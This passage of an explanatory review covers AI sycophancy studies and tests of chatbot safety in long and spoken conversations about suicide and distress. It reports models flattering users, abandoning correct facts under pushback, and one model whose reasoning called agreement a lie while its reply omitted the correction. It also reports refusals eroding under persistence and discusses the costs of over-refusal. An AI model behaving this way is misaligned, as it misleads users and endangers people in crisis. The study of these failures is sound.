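The vibe check came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI says some testers found the model slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries go further, reporting that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to HH's over-the-top validation and set up a Slack channel about sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to good numbers than to a few people's unease.

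### What has OpenAI changed since?

OpenAI promised a long list of changes, and has reported progress on several:

| Promise in spring 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI published results for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Revise how it uses feedback | OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had done so |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | OpenAI was still working on how to measure long-term usefulness in August 2025 |
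| Let users choose a personality | Users could do this by November 2025 |
| Announce even subtle updates | Release notes in 2026 listed several changes of tone |

The announcement about feedback in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) doesn't explain what changed, so nobody outside the company can check whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down data still serves as a reward. The post also doesn't mention two other promises, which were to offer users an optional early test and, probably more important, to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the live trial looks good.

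OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that the offline sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early live measurements, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI designed and ran these tests. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added a test for emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to the assistant.

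The commercial pressure remained. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's charge that OpenAI was optimising for engagement. OpenAI says it doesn't aim to hold people's attention, but it does track whether they return, reasoning that people come back to a useful product. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by year-end.

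### Do current models give in when users push back?

Besides flattering users after a single message, models can give in when users challenge their answers. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when the user asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average. *Not One Belief* found that challenges without new information made correct answers wrong and didn't fix wrong ones, so asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a poor way to check its answer.

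In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in much longer conversations. A simulated user asks a question that rests on a false belief, for instance that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. If the model corrects the belief, the user objects with a new argument in every message until the model gives in or the conversation reaches 25 turns. Other conversations start from a stereotype about a group of people. A model counts as having given in only if it states the false claim as a general truth in its own voice.

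| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false-fact figures include cases where the model didn't already know the fact, but these were only two to eight out of 100 per model. A five-turn test would have made all four models look far steadier than they were.

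Models were worse at defending facts than at resisting stereotypes. Tang and colleagues think this reflects tuning, since developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but have no equivalent training for defending a correct fact against a stubborn user. The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, but it suggests that more knowledge wouldn't help much. When DeepSeek gave in on a fact, its reasoning tokens still contained the correct one 83% of the time. In the traffic-light conversation, its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) also found that the reasoning stayed correct while the stated answer changed over eight turns of pushback.

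Emotional appeals weakened the model's position most often, in 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 20.0% for fallacious appeals to logic. A model may therefore be least reliable with someone who is upset.

These percentages come from a stress test. Few people would dispute a fact about traffic lights with a chatbot 24 times, and the simulated user could never accept a correction. The simulated user's skill also mattered a lot, since DeepSeek gave in on 50% of the facts within five turns when the user adapted to its replies, but only 20% when the user followed a fixed script. Claude Sonnet 5 played the simulated user and also judged the replies, including its own, although a human checker agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

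*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that sycophancy benchmarks each fix details that can affect the score, such as the number of turns and whether the user names a wrong answer. More turns don't always make models more sycophantic. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested questions about images, pressure over several turns made models' reasoning more sycophantic on one medical dataset and less so on the others.

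A model that never changed its answer would do perfectly in *SPINE*, where the user is always wrong. Real users are sometimes right, so a developer needs a second set of conversations in which the user presents good evidence and the model should change its answer.

### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of Reddit forum disputes in which readers had judged the user to be in the wrong.

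The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version supported the user's actions and the other disapproved of them. People who talked to the supportive version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies as better and said they were more likely to use it again. Across the experiments, 50% of people who got supportive replies apologised or admitted fault when writing to the other person in the conflict, compared with 75% of those who got disapproving ones.

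That study had no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from the disapproval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include one. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal topics every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or used no assistant. Those with the flattering assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best than that its advice was objective.

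Talking to a flattering chatbot brought people's decisions closer together in one experiment, although the results above suggest that flattery should push people further towards whatever they already wanted to do. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 people and 30 tasks, such as choosing investments or deciding how much money to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than it was without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82.3% expected the opposite.

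This is probably because the chatbot's replies were biased but still contained useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a more flattering version, which people found less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. It brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but left them no further apart than having no chatbot.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Advice about an investment can contain facts the user didn't know, whereas someone describing a quarrel usually supplies all the facts, so the model has less to add except a judgment. Also, Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with a critical one. People may like validation only up to a point. HH's success in the live trial seems to contradict this, but HH also included other improvements that users may have liked.

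### Should developers train on ratings at all?

The best argument for using ratings is that experts don't know what users need. Paid raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and they rarely have the problem they are reading about. Han and colleagues ran their heart predictor on a fixed set of prompts and found that its results had a correlation of 0.95 with how many hearts ten new models received from real users. Ratings also reveal failures. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users identified the flattery within days, after the offline tests had missed it.

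Former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Experiments with flattered users support his concern, since people gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologise.

One proposed remedy is to delay the rating. In *RLHS* (2025), the rater gives feedback only after seeing a simulation of what happens when the user acts on the advice. The novelist would see simulated rejections before rating the reply that called the chapter brilliant. This can work only as well as the simulation does, and waiting for real rejections could take months. Measuring whether people return to the product is much easier, but it would not have stopped the April update, because HH did well on that measure.

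Han and colleagues suggest another fix, which is to count hearts only when a reply already has a high helpfulness score. In the earlier example, a minimum of 7 on the primary signal would rule out the flattering reply whatever the weight on ratings. This works only if the primary signal gives flattering replies low scores.

The simplest remedy is a separate sycophancy test before release, which OpenAI has adopted. But one test won't cover every kind of flattery. A model could defend every fact about traffic lights and still praise a weak novel. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says, "I think I did something wrong", and a model that replies, "You did what's right for you". The reply both disagrees with the user and flatters them. *GPT-5s Are Alive* warns that training against obvious sycophancy may produce a subtler kind that users don't notice. Developers can reduce that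 risk by keeping some of their test conversations out of training.

Developers could also ask users whether a reply was flattering instead of whether they liked it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who answered a questionnaire about flattery easily distinguished chatbots built to flatter from less flattering ones. Milder flattery may be harder to spot, since many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the supportive model as objective or fair.

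User ratings are probably safer as a way to find conversations worth reading than as a direct reward. If a novelist gives honest criticism of a chapter a thumbs-down, the criticism may have been wrong or merely unwelcome. The developer needs someone to read the chapter before deciding which reply to train on.

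## Do safety behaviours hold in long and spoken conversations?

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points a user to a crisis line when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many more messages over a long period, it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI published the post on the day that the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company.

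Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists claims for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had technology that could identify and stop dangerous conversations, and used it to block requests for copyrighted material but not in conversations about self-harm. According to Fortune (2025), it also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Raine's conversations were and let them continue because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. TIME (2025) reports that an amended complaint in October alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before his death. The family's lawyers said this changed their case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

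None of this is a court finding. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint used selected parts of the chats that need more context. OpenAI's August post describes a general weakness and doesn't say what happened in Raine's conversations. In December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

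### Risk that no single message shows

Software that checks each message separately can catch an explicit statement of intent, but it will miss a pattern. Suppose one user in 500 is in serious trouble, and that remarks such as "not sleeping well" are three times as common among those users as among everyone else. If $p_0$ is the chance of trouble before any remark, $r$ is how many times more common each remark is, and the remarks are independent, then after $k$ remarks

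$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; r^k$$

One remark raises the chance from 0.2% to 0.6%, and five raise it to about 33%. The true rise would be smaller because real remarks overlap. For example, people who sleep badly often concentrate badly too. But a checker that assesses each message separately would give each one a 0.6% chance, which is too low for any sensible threshold to flag.

Human services make the same mistake. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, cite a British government analysis of domestic homicide reviews. In six of the reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if somebody had considered the earlier assessments together.

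Guardrails, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe, may still miss unsafe text when given the whole conversation. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 of them by surrounding unsafe text with harmless filler. WildGuard-7B caught 86% of the unsafe examples when the input was about 250 tokens long, 14% at 4,000 tokens and almost none at 32,000. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B declined much less, from 84% to 69%.

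The assistant reads the whole conversation, so it could notice a pattern that a message-by-message checker can't. But models that struggle to combine facts spread across several messages may also struggle to combine remarks about a user's life, especially when the latest message is an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that persistence can also weaken refusals. A model may refuse a harmful request at first but become less consistent after repeated attempts.

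### The October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It published its results later that month in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
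| Fall in poor replies in live use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in poor replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, August to October | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

The Decoder calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, the small percentages of users amount to about 560,000 people in the first column and 1.2 million in each of the others. OpenAI calls its estimates rough, and some people belong in more than one column.

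More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, for example by writing ideal replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists also graded more than 1,800 replies from the new and older models. They agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable, so the scores depend partly on who graded.

The headline claim, a reduction of 65 to 80%, comes from live use. The clinicians found smaller reductions, even though they compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. A further cut of 65% would bring the total reduction to about 74%, but the clinicians found 39%. Both figures can be right, because the clinicians graded only difficult conversations. However, someone in an acute crisis is probably more likely to have a difficult conversation than an average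 one, so the clinicians' figure may be the better guide for them.

The automated scores probably overstate the new model's improvement, because OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Almost any other model would do better on tests chosen that way. OpenAI also created the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around the time of the update and ran the August model on them afterwards. On its older self-harm tests, OpenAI reported smaller gains, from 0.874 to 0.933 for users expressing intent and from 0.805 to 0.890 for requests for instructions.

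OpenAI built a new set of difficult long conversations to test for the weakness it had described in August, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. It doesn't say how long the conversations were, or whether the figure counts replies or whole conversations. If it counts replies, and each were safe 95% of the time independently of the others, only 36% of difficult conversations with 20 replies would be free of unsafe ones.

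### Moving a conversation to another model

OpenAI also began routing sensitive conversations to safer models, and listed this among its safeguards in a statement to Futurism about the amended Raine complaint. Routing protects users of older models without OpenAI having to retrain those models.

Any bad replies from the previous model remain in the conversation, though, and the safer model may continue in the same way. OpenAI tests for this offline, typically using very long conversations that already contain undesired replies from past models, according to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). A user who has just confided something may also notice the new model's different manner and feel rebuffed.

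The same document shows that a later model can lose some of the gains. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational than its predecessor, did slightly worse than the October model on the offline tests for mental health and emotional reliance. Early live measurements suggested that it did slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. Live trials can hardly give more certain results because these events are so rare. At a rate of 0.07%, a week-long trial with 100,000 users would include about 70 people with signs of psychosis or mania, and only some of them would get a poor reply.

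### Safety summaries

A new chat normally starts with an empty context. If a user describes a plan to hurt themselves in one chat and asks an otherwise ordinary question in a new chat days later, answering may be dangerous, and the model cannot detect the danger.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about the earlier conversation. The system keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use such context, for instance by refusing to give a particular detail or calming the conversation down. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

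OpenAI reports these improvements in how often its models gave the intended safe reply:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

It gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In the first case, the model would still fail most of the time.

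The percentages limit how high the starting rates could have been. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so a model whose success rate rose by half must have started at 67% or lower. This means OpenAI's models failed at least a third of these long suicide and self-harm tests before the update, or at least half if OpenAI means percentage points. The tests were deliberately hard, so this isn't the failure rate in ordinary use, but it is useful to compare it with the 95% reliability that OpenAI reported seven months earlier on a different set of long conversations.

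OpenAI also graded the summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later chats. In everyday conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without summaries.

### Five remarks, together or apart

Peart and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested the problem independently in June and July 2026. They and three mental health support workers in London wrote a conversation of everyday requests, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. They added five remarks that suggested depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each at three levels of seriousness. No remark amounted to a crisis by itself. One version had all five remarks in the user's 21st message, and the other had one in each of messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and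 21.

Both versions were the same length, so any difference comes from spreading the remarks out. Two of the support workers decided how strong a reply each case needed, from gently suggesting support to dealing with the person's safety before the task. They almost never decided that a case needed a weaker reply when the remarks were spread out.

| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks apart | Suggested some support, remarks apart |
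|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

Although GPT-5.5 scored only 3%, it suggested some form of support in 71% of the conversations, usually less firmly than the support workers wanted. Grok 4.3 failed in a more serious way, because its last reply didn't acknowledge the distress at all in 57% of conversations.

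The scores come only from the reply to message 21. A model that urged the user to see a doctor at message 16 and didn't repeat the advice would get no credit, which may account for some of the drop. The model judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company as the two best performers. However, one of the researchers graded 80 replies without seeing which version they came from, and those grades closely matched the judge's. The models ran without a system prompt, reasoning tokens or the other safeguards of a finished product, so the test doesn't measure ChatGPT with its safety summaries.

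Peart and colleagues suggest that the companies' written guidelines may explain part of the difference. Anthropic asks Claude to protect a user's interests and to volunteer information the user would want. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should not override what the user has requested. A model that follows the second rule closely might finish the pasta recipe and do nothing more. The researchers can't confirm this explanation from their data, but they propose testing it by running one model with two system prompts that differ only in which of these rules they include.

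Two other experiments suggest that the length of a conversation and the way its messages are presented both affect safety behaviour. In one, researchers inserted suicidal statements into real therapy transcripts after zero to 200 turns, and models flagged them less reliably the later they came. In the other, three assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when a single prompt contained all the user's messages, but in 50% when the same messages formed a five-turn conversation. The single prompt also told the assistant to consider every earlier statement, which may explain some of the difference.

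### Simulated patients

A scripted user's messages are written in advance, so they may not answer the model's questions. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a test mostly by staff of the mental health company Spring Health, instead uses 100 simulated users who differ in their level of suicide risk and in how openly they talk about it. Ten of them have no suicide risk. Conversations last up to 30 turns. The researchers applied the test to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.

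A model judge then answers up to 35 narrow questions about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human help, stayed supportive and was honest about being an AI. Early versions gave the judge the whole rubric at once, which made it hard to tell why a chatbot had lost marks. Narrow questions make the failure easy to identify and graders more consistent. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 of these conversations. Their chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.77, and the judge agreed with them about as well. All six worked for Spring Health, so other clinicians might set the standard differently.

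VERA-MH's simulated users also needed correcting, because at first they wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues instructed them to leave if they weren't getting anything useful, and many then did so in apparent frustration. Each conversation starts afresh, so VERA-MH can't test whether a model retains what somebody told it last week. OpenAI has adopted the general approach. Its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 listed mental health tests with simulated users, along with its first tests for under-18s.

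### Safeguards while the model is speaking

A text product can check a reply before the user sees it, but with a voice model, the user may have already heard part of the reply when a checker finds a problem. GPT-Live listens and speaks at once, so it has no clear end of turn at which to run the check.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a system that continuously checks both sides of the conversation. If it finds something potentially unsafe, it can redirect the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call.

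OpenAI tested GPT-Live-1 against the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, its predecessor, on two sets of audio. Scores are the share of replies that met its safety rules:

| | Real recordings, old → new | Synthetic speech, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |

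The real recordings come from users who agreed to share them, and often include longer histories, ambiguous remarks and people who keep trying to steer the model. OpenAI made the synthetic set by generating requests from its written safety policies and turning them into speech. This allows the set to cover rare situations, but makes each risk more obvious than in the real recordings. A model that learned those policies well should do well on the synthetic set, but may still handle a rambling call badly.

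The emotional reliance results show why a developer needs to test on both synthetic conversations and real recordings. The score improved a lot on the synthetic test but fell on the real recordings. OpenAI says the fall isn't statistically significant, so it may be chance. But it doesn't give the number of recordings, and a small test can miss a real decline. A decline is also plausible because OpenAI designed GPT-Live to feel more natural to talk to, which could encourage reliance. The smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, the default for free users, stayed at 0.78 on the real recordings.

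Both sets concentrate on cases where the old voice models did badly, which again favours the new ones. The scores also cover categories of content, not tone of voice. A caller in distress may hear a correct sentence as cold or impatient, and the table would not show that.

### Teaching a model to refuse out loud

Refusals written for a screen can sound stiff when spoken. Thinking Machines used a speech synthesiser to create spoken training examples for its interaction model, covering a range of forbidden topics. Some trained the model to refuse, and others trained it not to refuse harmless requests. The company aimed for refusals that sound natural but are as firm as written ones.

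It used an automated attacker to generate multi-turn refusal examples for long conversations, and tried to keep the model's spoken behaviour close to its behaviour in text. The only refusal score it published is 99% on HarmBench, a set of harmful written requests. The other voice models it tested scored 98 to 100%, so this test barely distinguishes them, and it provides little evidence of how the model behaves an hour into a phone call.

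### Emotional reliance

OpenAI counts a user as emotionally reliant when they show signs of attachment to the model at the expense of other people, their obligations or their own well-being. This reliance can develop even when no single reply is wrong. For example, a kind reply every evening for three months may help someone through a divorce, or it may take the place of friends they have stopped calling.

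The best-known early evidence comes from two 2025 studies by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Peart and colleagues summarise the four-week randomised study, in which 981 people used a chatbot. Those who used it more each day reported greater loneliness and less socialising, but people largely choose how much they talk to a chatbot, so lonely people may have used it more. The other study looked at emotional use of ChatGPT, where conversations can run to thousands of turns over several weeks, compared with 20 or 30 turns in most safety tests.

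The later three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues controlled the chatbot's behaviour more directly. It found no drop in the time people spent with others, but those with a flattering assistant became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. So the evidence that chatbots change where people turn for advice is better than the evidence that they isolate people.

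Ordinary conversational habits may contribute. In a 2026 study based on interviews and shared transcripts, some people said a chatbot's follow-up questions led them back to the same worries and made the conversation hard to end. This complicates the case for training models to ask more questions. OpenAI's example of a good reply to somebody who prefers talking to AI combines a statement that they deserve connection with other people with a question about what makes talking to the model feel easier. A therapist might ask the same question, but it also gives the user a reason to keep talking to the model.

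### The costs of caution

OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms are unavoidable when detecting something rare. It estimates that 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million wrongly, so nearly nine in ten flags would be false.

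Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens next. If a flag is right with probability $p$, acting on it is worthwhile when

$$p\,B > (1-p)\,C$$

where $B$ is the benefit to a person at risk and $C$ is the cost to somebody who isn't. With $p$ at 12%, the benefit has to be more than about seven times the cost. Asking "how are you doing?" easily passes. Ending the conversation or contacting somebody's family may not. Peart and colleagues recommend testing models on mild remarks that don't add up to anything, such as one late night, to make sure that a more alert model doesn't keep interrupting ordinary chats.

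Closer monitoring also reduces privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says trained staff review flagged conversations and the company notifies the police of imminent and credible threats to others. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may be notified of possible acute distress, but they can't read the chats. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. These limits are reasonable, but the safety summaries add another record about some of the most private things people write, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any way to read or correct one.

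People may also say less if they think a person is listening. In a 2014 experiment that Peart and colleagues cite, participants who believed a virtual interviewer was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things than those who thought a person was involved. A safeguard that brings in human reviewers could therefore weaken one reason people talk to chatbots.

Some people who need to talk get a refusal, and many of them have few alternatives. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults for the charity Mental Health UK, 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing, and about a quarter of those gave long waits for other support as a reason. Two thirds of the users found it beneficial, and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These are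 people's own accounts, and we can't tell from them what would have happened without the chatbot.

Some women who had experienced domestic abuse stopped seeking help after a dismissive or judgmental reply from their doctor, which suggests that a cold response can do lasting harm. Nobody has established that a chatbot's refusal has the same effect, but a model that gives only a phone number to a user who confides in it may discourage that user from seeking help.

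In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to either answer fully or refuse is brittle when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI's newer method instead trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. In a conversation about distress, this could mean withholding a dangerous detail while continuing to respond supportively.

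*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a safety layer in which a small classifier uses the preceding conversation to look for risk, and a second component checks each warning before the chatbot gets any special guidance. The layer reduced missed crises without increasing overreactions or harming rapport, and it helped an open-source model more than a proprietary one. Experts may still disagree about the right reply. In another study, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some prioritised safety and others prioritised keeping the person engaged or cultural context.

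### What the law requires

California's SB 243, the best-known law on companion chatbots, requires developers to maintain a protocol for suicidal thoughts, suicide and self-harm that includes referral to crisis services. The governor signed it on 13 October 2025, and Peart and colleagues still described it as a current requirement in November 2026. A New York law, in effect since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, as well as referral.

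These duties address explicit statements, which single-message tests already cover. Peart and colleagues point out that neither law deals with distress that emerges indirectly and gradually. A chatbot could give a crisis line every time someone states an intention to die, which is what the laws require at that moment, and still miss all five of the scattered remarks in Peart and colleagues' test. In the UK, general-purpose assistants have so far mostly fallen outside the Online Safety Act's definitions, though the government has said it will act.

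In the United States, lawsuits may decide more than these statutes do. Google and the companion company Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' cases over teenagers' suicides. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October, and that many of their claims echo earlier ones against Meta. The San Francisco Focal, a local outlet, counts 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco. From the chat transcripts in such cases, a court could see what a finished product did over months of use, which no published test has measured.
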